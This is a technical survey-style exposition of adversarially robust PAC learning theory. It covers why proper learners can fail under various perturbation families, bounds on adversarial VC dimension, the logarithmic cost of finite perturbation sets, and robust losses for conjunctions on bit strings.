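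The general proof uses an argument that Montasser and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a class designed for the purpose. For each set T of m inputs, let D_T be the uniform distribution over the other 2m. The classifier h_T has zero robust risk on D_T, so the problem is realizable. If the learner returns the classifier for some other set T′, it is wrong on the inputs that are in T′ but not in T, and its robust risk on D_T is

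1/2 − |T ∩ T′|/(2m).

The learner therefore needs T′ to overlap with T as much as possible. Suppose we choose T uniformly at random from the sets of m inputs. The learner sees at most m inputs in its m examples, all outside T, so at least 2m remain unseen. Every set of m unseen inputs is still equally likely to be T, because each would have produced this sample with the same probability. Each unseen input is therefore in T with probability at most 1/2, and the expected overlap between T and T′ is at most m/2. This makes the expected risk at least 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

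Returning a W-bounded classifier that is not one of the h_T does not help the learner. Any such classifier is robustly wrong on every input in some set T′, and possibly on others, so its risk is at least that of the classifier for T′.

The expected risk averages at least 1/4 over T, so it is at least 1/4 for some particular T. For that T, let p be the probability that the risk exceeds 1/8. The risk is never more than 1, so its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. This bound must be at least 1/4, so p is at least 1/7.

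We can strengthen both constants with the same calculation, although the paper does not do this. Each h_T has risk at most 1/2, so we can replace the bound of 1 in the last step with 1/2, which raises the probability from 1/7 to 1/3. We can also take 100m inputs, with one piece of the sphere for every set of 90m of them, and draw the data from the remaining 10m. The expected risk of any proper learner is then at least 9/11, or about 0.82, and more extreme proportions bring it as close to 1 as we like, even though some member of the class has zero robust risk.

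### The role of the bound W

All the labels in the proof are −1, so labeling every input −1 would be correct. Without the bound, a proper learner could do this by choosing a halfspace whose boundary lies outside the sphere. The bound excludes every such halfspace, so every classifier in the class labels part of the sphere +1. The learner can easily infer that −1 is the right label everywhere, but it has to choose some inputs to label +1 without knowing which ones never occur.

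An improper learner can avoid this difficulty. In the circle example, it can take a majority vote of the lines for inputs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. The arcs these lines cut off are disjoint, so at most one of the three lines labels any given point of the circle +1. The majority vote therefore labels the whole circle −1 and has zero robust loss on all six inputs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues restate their theorem for "any learning algorithm", but their proof covers only proper learners, and the broader claim is false. Montasser and colleagues had already proved in 2019 that finite VC dimension is enough for improper learning under every perturbation family. In 2026, Montasser and, independently, Hanneke and Shaeiri showed that majority votes achieve the ordinary realizable rate under every such family.

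Hanneke and Shaeiri also give a condition under which proper learning succeeds for any regions. The condition is that, for any vote among members of H, a single member of H agrees with the majority at every point where the share of dissenting votes is below a fixed threshold. W-bounded classifiers do not meet this condition for any threshold. If many of them with disjoint caps vote, the vote is almost unanimous for −1 at every point of the sphere, but no W-bounded classifier labels the whole sphere −1.

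### The robust loss class is infinite even without the bound

Arbitrary regions also break uniform convergence for linear classifiers, whatever the bound W. Take n inputs with label −1 and divide the sphere into 2ⁿ − 1 pieces, one for each non-empty set of inputs. As before, the perturbation set of an input is the union of the pieces whose sets contain it. For each non-empty set T, the classifier that cuts a cap off the piece for T is robustly wrong on exactly the inputs in T. Every pattern of losses therefore occurs except the one with no errors.

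For the class of all halfspaces, a boundary outside the sphere gives the missing pattern, so the robust loss class shatters all n examples. With the bound, we leave out one input. The classifier that is wrong only on that input makes no errors on the other n − 1, so the robust loss class shatters those. Giving each n its own group of inputs, as before, produces a single perturbation family under which halfspaces have infinite adversarial VC dimension, with or without the bound.

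A halfspace is robustly correct on an input x with label −1 if the largest value of a·z, over all z in U(x), is below b. In the proof of the d + 1 theorem, where the regions are balls of one shape, this largest value is a·x plus the radius times ‖a‖, and ‖a‖ is the same for every input. For arbitrary regions, the largest values for different inputs and directions need not be related. The construction uses 2ⁿ − 1 directions, and whether the largest value is above W is set separately for each input and direction.

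This requires many directions, so it does not work on a line, which has only two. In one dimension, a classifier consists of a threshold and a choice of which side to label +1. For either choice, the robust loss on each example changes only once as the threshold moves along the line. So n examples have at most 2(n + 1) loss patterns, which is fewer than 2ⁿ when n ≥ 4. The adversarial VC dimension on a line is therefore at most 3 for any regions, and RERM succeeds.

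Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) had already shown, in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, that the adversarial VC dimension can be infinite in the plane. Strategic classification studies people who alter their own data to get a label they prefer. The paper's construction places the inputs close together and gives each possible labelling of them its own point on a circle. Each input's region is the polygon whose corners are the points for the labellings that give that input +1. A line that separates one labelling's point from the other points then produces that labelling.

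Sundaram and colleagues also show that, for regions of one shape, the d + 1 bound still holds when people differ in which label they prefer and how strongly.

A proper learner can still succeed when the adversarial VC dimension is infinite. Without the bound W, RERM can fail on this construction if it breaks ties badly, but a proper learner that defaults to labeling everything −1 succeeds.

### Requiring convex regions does not help

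Requiring each region to be convex does not avoid the problem for linear classifiers. The perturbation sets in these proofs consist of scattered pieces, but as with balls, we can replace each set by its convex hull without changing the robust loss of any halfspace on any example. The theorem about proper learners therefore still holds, and the adversarial VC dimension is still infinite.

In the circle example, the hull of an input's five arcs is a disc with flat sides where arcs are missing. A flat side across one missing arc removes a sliver only about 0.02 thick. For larger m, we can arrange the pieces around the circle so that no input lacks a long run of neighbouring pieces. The convex regions of different inputs are then all very close to the full disc, and so almost identical to each other.

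If every region were the same disc, shifted to its own input, the adversarial VC dimension would be 3. Arbitrarily small variations in the disc's shape can make it infinite, so the d + 1 theorem needs the regions to have exactly the same shape.

We can even make every region a ball in some norm, centred on its own input. Sundaram and colleagues do this for the infinite adversarial VC dimension. We can do it for the theorem about proper learners by slightly changing the sphere construction, though this change is in neither paper. We assign the same set T to opposite pieces of the sphere, so that each region is symmetric about the origin, and take convex hulls. We then place the inputs very close to the origin and shift each region to centre it on its own input. Each cap has some slack between it and the edge of its piece, so sufficiently small shifts do not affect the argument. Under the resulting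 norm balls, every proper learner of W-bounded classifiers fails, although each input needs its own norm.

### Are the regions too artificial to matter?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves describe the regions in their proof as combinatorial and impractical. One problem is their size. They spread around the whole sphere, so the adversary can replace an input with one on the opposite side of the origin, about 2W away. Rescaling the problem can make this distance as small as we like, but W shrinks in proportion, so the perturbations are always large compared with the range of boundaries that the class allows. In the usual picture of an adversarial example, by contrast, the adversary makes a change that a person would hardly notice.

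The regions must also be extremely precise. In two dimensions, defeating a learner that sees 10 examples takes 30 inputs and 30,045,015 arcs. Each input's perturbation set contains 10,015,005 of those arcs. The arcs are so short that the caps fit inside them only if R exceeds W by no more than about 5 parts in 10¹⁵.

A sphere in more dimensions has room for more caps, so the requirement is less severe. A rough count of how many caps fit shows that, for large d, R can exceed W by about 1% if m = d, but by only about one part in 10¹⁷ if m = 10d, which is finer than the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Linear classifiers need on the order of d examples even without an adversary, so the sphere construction needs unrealistic precision only when the learner has much more data than it would ordinarily need.

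Regions whose shape varies are still worth studying because many linear classifiers operate on features computed from the input rather than on the input itself. In their 2020 paper on halfspaces, Montasser and colleagues point out that a feature map can turn a simple perturbation set into a complicated, non-convex one. For example, if the input is a number x and the features are x and x², the interval from x − r to x + r becomes a piece of a parabola whose shape depends on x. The regions in feature space therefore have many shapes even though the adversary has the same radius everywhere, and the d + 1 theorem no longer applies.

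Proper learning may still succeed for such features. Polynomial features of bounded degree, for instance, have too much algebraic structure to encode arbitrary sets of inputs in the way the proof requires. But the theorem rules out any guarantee for proper learners that depends only on the VC dimension and holds for all perturbation families, even for a class as simple as lines that pass close to the origin. A positive result for proper learning must therefore assume more about the regions or the class.

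## Classes of VC dimension one that ordinary balls make hard

Linear classifiers need no extra data under balls of a fixed radius, but other classes can become harder to learn under the same balls, even if their VC dimension is only 1. For some of these classes, no proper learner succeeds, however much data it has.

### Marking one point of a grid

Cullina and colleagues gave an early example in the same 2018 paper as their theorem on halfspaces. The inputs are the points of the integer grid in d dimensions, and each classifier labels one point +1 and every other point −1. The class has VC dimension 1 because no classifier labels two points +1.

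The adversary may change every coordinate by up to 1, so each perturbation set is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, a cube of 3^d grid points. On an example with label −1, a classifier makes a robust error exactly when its marked point lies in the cube around the input. In two dimensions, take the inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both with label −1. The cubes around them are nine-point squares that share only the origin.

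| Marked point | Distance to (−1, 1) | Distance to (1, −1) | Robustly wrong at |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | both inputs |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | (−1, 1) only |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | (1, −1) only |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | neither input |

All four patterns of losses occur, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples. The same idea works in d dimensions with d inputs, where input i has −1 in coordinate i and 1 in all the others. The marked points are the 2^d points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Such a point is at distance 1 from input i if its coordinate i is 0, and at distance 2 if that coordinate is 1. The classifier is therefore robustly wrong on exactly those inputs i for which the marked point has a 0 in coordinate i, so every pattern of losses occurs. The adversarial VC dimension is at least d, although v is 1.

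It is also at most 2d, by a short argument that is not in the paper. Every classifier is robustly wrong on every example with label +1, because the cube around the input contains unmarked points. A shattered set can therefore contain only examples with label −1, and on these a classifier is robustly wrong exactly when the input is in the cube around its marked point. Any 2d + 1 inputs include a subset of at most 2d that attains the lowest and highest values in every coordinate. A cube containing this subset also contains the remaining inputs, so no classifier is robustly wrong on the subset and robustly correct on another input. RERM therefore succeeds in any fixed dimension, but its guarantee gets worse as d grows.

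### A large loss class is not yet a failure

Cullina and colleagues conclude that an adversary can slow convergence to the best classifier. This is true of RERM if it breaks ties badly. Suppose the d inputs above are equally likely and the learner sees d/2 examples. One of the classifiers has no robust errors on the sample but is robustly wrong on every input the learner has not seen, which is at least half of them. The classifier that marks (1, …, 1) has zero robust risk, but the two tie on the sample, so RERM can return either.

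A different proper learner needs no data. Since every classifier is robustly wrong on examples with label +1, the learner can only influence how often an input with label −1 falls in the cube around its marked point. The grid is infinite, so the learner can take N points whose cubes do not overlap and mark one at random. The cubes have a total probability of at most 1, so the cube around the marked point has an average probability of at most 1/N. With N = 400, the marked point's cube has a probability above 0.05 for at most 5% of the random choices, whatever the distribution and the dimension.

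This works because the class always contains classifiers whose marked point is out of reach of the perturbations. Removing those classifiers makes proper learning harder. For example, we can take the 3m inputs of this kind in 3m dimensions and keep only the classifiers whose marked point has m zeros and 2m ones. Each set of m inputs then has one classifier that is robustly wrong on exactly that set. Bounded linear classifiers had the same pattern of losses in the sphere construction, so m examples are again too few for any proper learner. This variant, which is not in the paper either, needs more dimensions as m grows, while a construction from 2019 needs only a line.

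### One classifier for each bit string

Montasser and colleagues proved that no proper learner can robustly learn a certain class of VC dimension at most 1, even in the realizable setting and with every perturbation set a ball of the same radius r. The result holds in a space of any dimension. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) points out that this includes the real line, where the balls are intervals of equal length. Linear classifiers on the line, by contrast, are easy to learn robustly with any perturbation sets.

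The construction starts with m inputs, the centres, far enough apart that the balls around them do not overlap. Every centre has the label +1. The class contains one classifier h_b for each string b of m bits, and we want h_b to be robustly wrong at centre i exactly when bit i is 1. For each bit of b that equals 1, we choose a point in the corresponding ball that is not a centre and that no other classifier uses. The classifier h_b labels its own chosen points −1 and everything else +1.

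Here is one way to do this on a line, with r = 1 and centres at 0 and 3.

| Bit string | Points with label −1 | Robustly wrong at |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | none | neither centre |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 01 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 11 | 0.4 and 3.4 | both centres |

The VC dimension is 1 because no point gets the label −1 from more than one classifier. To shatter two points p and q, the class would need one classifier that labels both −1 and another that labels p −1 and q +1, but two classifiers can't both label p −1. The dimension is not 0 because a single marked point receives both labels.

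The robust loss class nevertheless shatters all m centres. For any pattern of losses, the classifier whose bit string has ones exactly where the pattern has errors produces that pattern.

The two dimensions differ so much because the VC dimension counts labellings of points fixed in advance, but the adversary can choose a different point in the ball for each classifier, so the losses on m examples depend on m·2^(m−1) marked points. For halfspaces under balls, the dual norm relates the losses at different inputs, but here a classifier's mark in one ball is unrelated to its mark in another.

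Without an adversary, the problem would be trivial. Every classifier labels every centre correctly, so they all have zero ordinary error.

### Removing the easy answer and joining the classes

The full class contains the classifier for the all-zeros string, which is an easy answer because it is robustly correct at every centre. Montasser and colleagues therefore take 3m centres and keep only the classifiers whose strings have exactly m ones. Each is robustly wrong at m centres and robustly correct at the other 2m. Removing the other classifiers cannot raise the VC dimension.

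The losses are the same as in the sphere construction, so the averaging argument of the previous section applies unchanged, and m examples are too few for any proper learner. For m = 2, the class has 15 classifiers on six balls, one for each of the 15 lines on the circle.

As in the sphere construction, each sample size m gets its own group, here of 3m centres, and none of the balls overlap. Montasser and colleagues combine the classifiers of all the groups into one class. Without an adjustment, a learner with data from group 5 could return a classifier from group 6, which has no marks in the balls of group 5 and is robustly correct at all of their centres. They therefore make each classifier also label the centres of every other group −1, so that a classifier from the wrong group is wrong on every example.

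The additional −1 labels do not raise the VC dimension, because the combined class cannot shatter any pair of points:

- If one of the points is a marked point, only one classifier labels it −1, so the earlier argument applies.
- Two centres in the same group always get the same label.
- Two centres in different groups never both get the label +1, because each classifier gives that label to the centres of only one group.
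- Every point that is neither a centre nor a marked point always gets the label +1.

The combined class therefore has VC dimension 1, but no number of examples is enough for a proper learner to learn it robustly. On the hard distributions, one example is enough for ordinary learning, because it identifies the group and every classifier in that group has zero ordinary error. Adding a complexity penalty or minimizing a smoother substitute for the robust loss does not help, because the output is still in the class.

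An improper learner can label everything +1, or take a majority vote of any three classifiers from the right group, as with the three lines on the circle.

Unlabelled data might instead help a proper learner, since it only needs to find out which inputs occur. In the robustly realizable setting, Ashtiani and colleagues show that proper learning is possible if the learner is given the distribution of the inputs or enough unlabelled inputs. But no fixed number of unlabelled inputs is enough for the combined class. All the labels in the construction are +1, so unlabelled inputs are exactly as informative as labelled ones, and the number needed grows with m.

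### Does the failure depend on isolated points?

The classifiers in this construction are strange because each errs at isolated points, which an adversary has to hit exactly and random noise would almost never hit. Two later papers changed the construction in ways that test how much this isolation matters.

The first change makes the failure independent of the radius. In the 2019 class, a small enough ball around a centre contains no marks, so an adversary with a much smaller radius is harmless. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) replaces each mark with an infinite sequence of marks that converges to the centre, so every ball around the centre, however small, contains some of them. With r = 1 and a centre at 0, one classifier marks 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and another marks 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. Each classifier uses a different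 prime, and powers of different primes never coincide, so the VC dimension is still 1.

The slack in the radius that helped learners of halfspaces does not help here. If the centres are far enough apart, each classifier has the same losses at radius r and at a larger radius such as 2r, so a proper learner judged at radius r still fails to match the best robust risk at 2r.

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, replace the isolated points with regions of positive volume. They also use a more lenient loss, which counts a classifier as wrong on an example only if it mislabels more than a fixed share ρ of the ball. If ρ is 10%, for example, every classifier in their class mislabels the same tenth of each ball, which is the most the loss permits. On balls where its bit is 1, a classifier also mislabels a small region of its own,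 which takes it over the limit. These small regions do not overlap, so the VC dimension is at most 1, and proper learners fail with the same constants as before, 1/8 and 1/7.

So the failure can occur even when random noise has some chance of hitting the errors. But the private regions must be tiny, because each ball has to fit one for every classifier that errs there. In the version that shatters 30 centres, each region fills less than a billionth of its ball. The construction depends on a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at a sharp threshold, which allows even such a small region to matter.

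Raman and colleagues show that a gradual loss removes the problem. Minimizing the training loss works for every class of finite VC dimension if the loss is a function, with bounded slope, of the mislabelled share of the ball. Mislabelling a billionth of the ball then has almost no effect on the loss. This form of robustness is weaker, since a classifier can have a low loss even if an adversary who searches the whole ball would always find an error.

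### What a condition for proper learning has to involve

The regions here are natural but the class is contrived, the reverse of the theorem on bounded linear classifiers. So a familiar class is not enough on its own to give a guarantee for proper learners, and neither are ball-shaped regions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest looking for conditions that the class and the regions satisfy jointly, though they doubt these will be easy to find.

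One joint condition is a finite adversarial VC dimension. Ashtiani and colleagues (2020) split this condition into two parts. They define the margin area of a classifier h as the set of inputs x for which U(x) contains a point that h labels differently from x. A classifier is robustly wrong on an example exactly when it mislabels the input or the input lies in its margin area. If the class and the collection of its margin areas both have finite VC dimension, RERM succeeds. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, each produces only polynomially many patterns on n examples. The two patterns together determine the robust losses, so the number of loss patterns is at most the product of two polynomials, which is less than 2ⁿ for large n.

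The condition holds for a halfspace under balls, where the margin area is a strip along the boundary. It fails for the bit-string classes because the margin area of h_b contains exactly the centres whose bit is 1, so the margin areas shatter the centres.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as a small change to the 2019 class shows. Adding the classifier that labels every input +1 raises the VC dimension from 1 to 2 and leaves the VC dimension of the robust loss class infinite, but it makes proper learning trivial. Every classifier in the class is robustly wrong on every example with label −1, because each ball contains points that the classifier labels +1. The new classifier is always right on the other examples, so it is the best member of the class under every distribution, and the learner can return it without any data. Adding a classifier can therefore make proper robust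 learning possible where it was impossible before, even though it can never lower the VC dimension used in ordinary learning.

A class can contain constant classifiers and still be hard to learn properly. We add one more ball, far from all the others, and have every classifier in the 2019 class label all of it −1. We then add both constant classifiers to the class. If half of the examples come from the centre of the new ball, with label −1, and the other half come from one of the hard distributions above, each constant classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/2. The learner must therefore choose among the original classifiers again, and their robust risks are half what they were. Proper learning fails for ε = 1/16, even though the VC dimension is at most 3. Neither modification is in the literature cited here, but both follow directly from the 2019 construction.

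This matters for neural networks because setting all of a network's weights to zero makes it a constant classifier, so any architecture that allows this has constants in its class. The original construction does not apply to such a class, but a modified one might. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper and improper learning differ for any neural network class of practical interest.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise left open which pairs of a hypothesis class and a perturbation family allow proper learning. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, characterize the pairs that are robustly learnable when the learner may output any classifier. Their characterization does not determine which pairs allow proper learning, because every class of finite VC dimension is learnable in this sense, including the one for which every proper learner fails.

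## Perturbation sets with at most k points: a logarithmic cost

The classes on which proper learners fail under ordinary balls depend on the fact that each ball can contain arbitrarily many marked points. If no perturbation set has more than k points, RERM succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension, and the number of examples it needs grows only logarithmically with k.

A perturbation set is finite when the adversary chooses from a finite list. For example, an adversary who may rotate an image by any whole number of degrees from −30 to 30 has k = 61. If the adversary may instead keep each word of a 20-word sentence or replace it with one of five synonyms, k is 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A data requirement proportional to this k would be impossible to meet in practice, but log₂ k is only about 52.

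### Counting the labellings

The proof counts how many loss patterns H can produce.

1. Take m labelled examples that the robust loss class shatters. Their perturbation sets contain at most km points in total.
2. The losses of a classifier on the m examples depend only on how it labels these km points. Two classifiers with different loss patterns must therefore label the points differently.
3. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, H produces at most (ekm/v)^v labellings of km points, where e is about 2.718.
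4. Shattering requires 2^m loss patterns, so 2^m ≤ (ekm/v)^v.

Taking logarithms and dividing by v gives m/v ≤ log₂(ek · m/v). The left side grows much faster than the right as m/v increases, so m/v is at most of order log k for k ≥ 2. The adversarial VC dimension is therefore at most of order v log k.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the simpler count (km)^v in step 3, which gives a bound of order v log(vk). The sharper count removes v from the logarithm and gives the form that Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) state in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*.

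For small v we can use the exact Sauer–Shelah count. When v = 3 and k = 10, twenty examples have at most 200 perturbed points, which allow up to 1,333,501 labellings, more than the 1,048,576 loss patterns that shattering requires. Twenty-one examples allow at most 1,543,676 labellings, fewer than the 2,097,152 patterns required, so the dimension is at most 20. The table gives this bound for other values of k, alongside a dimension that lines in the plane attain for some choice of perturbation sets.

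| Largest perturbation set (k) | Upper bound for any class with v = 3 | Lines in the plane can attain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 100 | 32 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 10 |
| 1 million | 75 | 20 |
| 1 billion | 107 | 30 |

From k = 10 onwards, each tenfold increase in k adds about 11 to the upper bound. For the word substitutions, the bound for a general class is about 59v.

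The last column comes from the earlier construction that divides a circle into one piece for each non-empty subset of the n inputs. If we shrink each piece to a single point, every perturbation set has k = 2ⁿ⁻¹ points, and lines still shatter all n = 1 + log₂ k examples.

These perturbation sets differ from input to input. If every input has the same list of shifts and the list is symmetric about zero, then by the d + 1 theorem the dimension stays at 3, however long the list is.

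A finite dimension means that RERM works by uniform convergence. According to Attias (2024), in *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2022 paper, it needs on the order of

- realizable: (v log k · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples
- agnostic: (v log k + log(1/δ))/ε² examples

Every perturbation set on a computer is finite. For example, if images have 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, and the adversary can change each pixel by up to 8 levels, then each image has at most 17⁷⁸⁴ replacements, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 3,205. The adversarial VC dimension is then at most about 3,220v for any class of VC dimension v. So RERM succeeds on such images with enough data whenever the class has finite VC dimension, but the guarantee may require thousands of times more data than ordinary learning.

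### When a proper learner has to pay the logarithm

The classes built from bit strings show that the factor of log k is sometimes unavoidable. To shatter m balls, that construction needs 2^(m−1) marked points in each ball, because half of all bit strings have a 1 in any given position. The other points of a ball don't affect any losses, so we can reduce each perturbation set to its centre and marked points. This gives k = 2^(m−1) + 1 and an adversarial VC dimension of at least 1 + log₂(k − 1), although v is 1.

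Every proper learner fails on the version with 3m centres and exactly m ones in each string, though a large dimension alone would not guarantee this. Each perturbation set there consists of its centre and one marked point for every way of choosing the other m − 1 ones from the remaining 3m − 1 positions. That is 165 marked points for m = 4, 245,157 for m = 8 and 417,225,900 for m = 12. So if perturbation sets may have a thousand points, 4 examples are too few for any proper learner to guarantee a robust risk of at most 1/8 with probability above 6/7. With a million points, 8 examples are too few, and with a billion, 12 are too few. Montasser and colleagues conclude that a proper learner sometimes needs a factor of at least log k, whatever the VC dimension.

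A small extension of their construction shows that the upper bound on the adversarial VC dimension also has the right dependence on v. The extension uses v copies of a bit-string class, placed far apart, and each classifier combines any choice of one member from each copy. The VC dimension is then at most v, while the adversarial VC dimension is at least v(1 + log₂(k − 1)). Therefore, no general upper bound can be of smaller order than v log k.

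An improper learner can avoid the factor in the realizable setting, because the majority vote of Montasser achieves the ordinary rate whatever k is.

### From a factor of k to its logarithm

The model with a limited number of replacements goes back to Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*. In one of their examples, a company uses performance data to decide which employees deserve a bonus, but a manager may round an employee's reported hours up or down. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a mixture of classifiers from H and the adversary chooses a replacement for each input.

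Their algorithm needs only a procedure for ordinary ERM. It starts by giving every replacement of every training example the same weight, and it scales the weights so that they add up to 1 for each example. In each round it finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, then increases the weights of the replacements that this classifier mislabels. After about 4m ln(k)/ε² rounds, an equal mixture of the classifiers is within ε of the best mixture on the training sample. With 1,000 examples, the 61 rotations and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 1.6 million rounds.

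In this result k affects the computing time but not the amount of data. Feige and colleagues assume that H is finite, and their sample size is log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴, where |H| is the number of classifiers. The sample size doesn't depend on k because there are at most |H|^N different averages of N classifiers, however many points the perturbation sets contain. For single classifiers, a finite class has at most |H| loss patterns, so its adversarial VC dimension is at most log₂|H| under any perturbation family.

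The required sample size began to depend on the number of replacements, k, when Attias and colleagues extended the analysis to infinite classes of finite VC dimension v. Montasser and colleagues report that the conference version of that paper gave an agnostic sample size of order vk log(k)/ε². At k = 1,000, the factor k log k is a thousand times log k.

The factor of k arose because this analysis covers mixtures and uses a stricter loss than the error of a majority vote. The loss of a mixture is the largest share of its classifiers that mislabel any one replacement. Suppose at most one of three classifiers mislabels any given replacement, but every input has a replacement that one of them mislabels. The majority vote then has zero robust risk, but the mixture has a loss of 1/3. The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity of these losses. Averaging classifiers does not increase Rademacher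 complexity, but taking the worst of k replacements multiplies the bound by about √k. Since the complexity shrinks as 1/√m, offsetting this increase takes about k times as many examples.

In 2019 Montasser and colleagues reduced the dependence on k to log k, up to lower-order factors, with an improper learner. Their method uses boosting, which fits a series of classifiers and gives more weight to the points that earlier ones got wrong. In the realizable setting, a vote of about log(km) classifiers can label all km perturbed points correctly, and each classifier is determined by order v training examples. The vote therefore depends on only about v log(km) of the m examples. A rule that fits the whole sample but depends on so few of its examples is unlikely to do badly on new data.

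Montasser and colleagues did not know whether RERM or any other proper learner could match this. The counting argument above shows that RERM can, and it uses nothing more advanced than the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention that Montasser independently told them of the bound.

For the stricter loss on mixtures, Attias lists as an open question whether order v log(k)/ε² examples are enough. The known bounds are of order kv/ε² and v log(k)/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1, the second bound is smaller only when k exceeds about 650, ignoring constants and those factors.

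### Replacing the points with balls

The same counting argument works when each perturbation set is a union of at most k balls of radius r, even though such a set is infinite. Let w be the adversarial VC dimension of H when every perturbation set is a single ball of radius r. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the dimension is at most of order w log(wk) for unions of k balls.

To see why, take an example (x, y) whose perturbation set is a union of balls with centres c₁, …, c_k. A classifier is robustly wrong on this example exactly when it is robustly wrong on at least one of (c₁, y), …, (c_k, y) under single balls. The losses on m such examples therefore depend only on the single-ball losses on at most km examples. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, applied to the single-ball robust loss class, those losses form at most (ekm/w)^w patterns. This gives the same inequality as in the proof for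 finite sets, with w in place of v, so the sharper count again gives order w log k.

For lines in the plane, w is 3, so the upper bounds in the table also hold when k is the number of balls. Now suppose the adversary rotates a 28 by 28 pixel image by one of the 61 angles and then changes each pixel by up to r. The perturbation set is then a union of 61 ℓ∞ balls. For linear classifiers, w is 785 and the bound for the union is about 8,500, or 11 times w.

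The result is useful only when w is finite. For the bit-string classes that no proper learner can learn under balls, w is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee even when k is 1.

For linear classifiers, we can extend these bounds by combining them with the earlier results on halfspaces, although the paper does not do so. The balls in a union may have different radii, because the d + 1 bound for halfspaces holds when the radius varies. A polygon with k corners counts as k points, because a halfspace labels the polygon correctly exactly when it labels all the corners correctly. So if every perturbation set in the plane is a quadrilateral, the adversarial VC dimension of lines is at most 15, even if the quadrilaterals all have different shapes. Arbitrary convex regions can make this dimension infinite, but only if the number of corners has no upper limit.

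A region that is not a union of a few balls may still fit inside such a union. Suppose k balls of radius s cover U(x), and each ball intersects U(x). If the learner runs RERM on the union of these balls, its guarantee also holds against the original adversary, because U(x) lies inside the union. But the benchmark becomes the best robust risk on the union, which can be higher than on U(x) because the union may extend up to 2s beyond it.

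Smaller balls fit the region more closely but increase k. A region of diameter D in d dimensions may need on the order of (D/s)^d balls, so log k can reach about d log(D/s), which adds a factor of d to the data requirement. Thin regions need far fewer balls. If U(x) is a curve of length 10 and s is 0.1, about 50 balls are enough in any number of dimensions, and the bound is about 10.5w. A solid region of diameter 10 in 784 dimensions may need on the order of 100⁷⁸⁴ balls of that size, which raises the bound to more than 5,000w.

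## Conjunctions on bit strings: how the adversary's reach changes the data needed

For strings of d bits, the usual perturbation set is a Hamming ball, which contains every string the adversary can produce by flipping at most r bits of the input x. The ball has the same shape for every input. With d = 100 and r = 3, each ball contains 166,751 strings.

A monotone conjunction labels a bit string +1 if every bit in a chosen set is 1. For example, a filter could mark an email as spam if it contains three particular words. There are 2^d monotone conjunctions on d bits, and their VC dimension is d because they shatter the d strings that have exactly one 0.

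With the robust loss used so far, the radius does not affect the worst-case data requirement. The class has 2^d classifiers, so its adversarial VC dimension is at most d for any perturbation sets. In the realizable setting, RERM needs at most (d ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, by the standard bound for finite classes. For d = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 7,200 examples, whether the adversary flips no bits or 50.

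Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues found in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) that the radius matters a great deal under the alternative definition of robustness, which requires a classifier to match the true labelling rule throughout the ball.

### Two robust losses that can disagree

Let c be the true concept. For a classifier h and an input x, the fixed-label loss is 1 if h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in U(x), and the true-concept loss is 1 if h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x).

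Take strings of two bits, let c be "both bits are 1", and let the adversary flip one bit. The table compares c with the classifier that always outputs −1.

| Input | True label | c, fixed-label loss | c, true-concept loss | Always −1, fixed-label loss | Always −1, true-concept loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

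The adversary can change 01 to 11. The true label of 11 is +1, but the fixed-label loss still treats −1 as correct, so it penalizes the true concept c and not the constant −1 classifier. If all four inputs are equally likely, the robust risk under the fixed-label loss is 3/4 for c and 1/4 for the constant classifier. Under the other loss, it is 0 for c and 3/4 for the constant classifier.

This also happens with more than two bits. Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, shows that on uniformly random strings with r = 1, always answering −1 has a lower fixed-label risk than the true conjunction, however long the conjunction is.

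The choice of loss matters little for photographs of boats and dogs, which are rarely close to the true boundary, but it matters more for handwritten digits, where a small change can turn a 3 into an 8. The thesis therefore recommends the true-concept loss when many inputs lie close to the boundary.

A learner cannot compute the true-concept loss from labelled examples alone, because the true class of an input outside the training set is usually unavailable. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) prefers the fixed-label loss for this reason.

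### No guarantee for every distribution

Since c never errs under the true-concept loss, every problem with c in H is realizable. But the learner may now have to know the labels of strings that never occur in the data. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, as a result, no learner can succeed on every distribution, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. The only exceptions are trivial classes, which contain either one classifier or two classifiers that disagree on every string.

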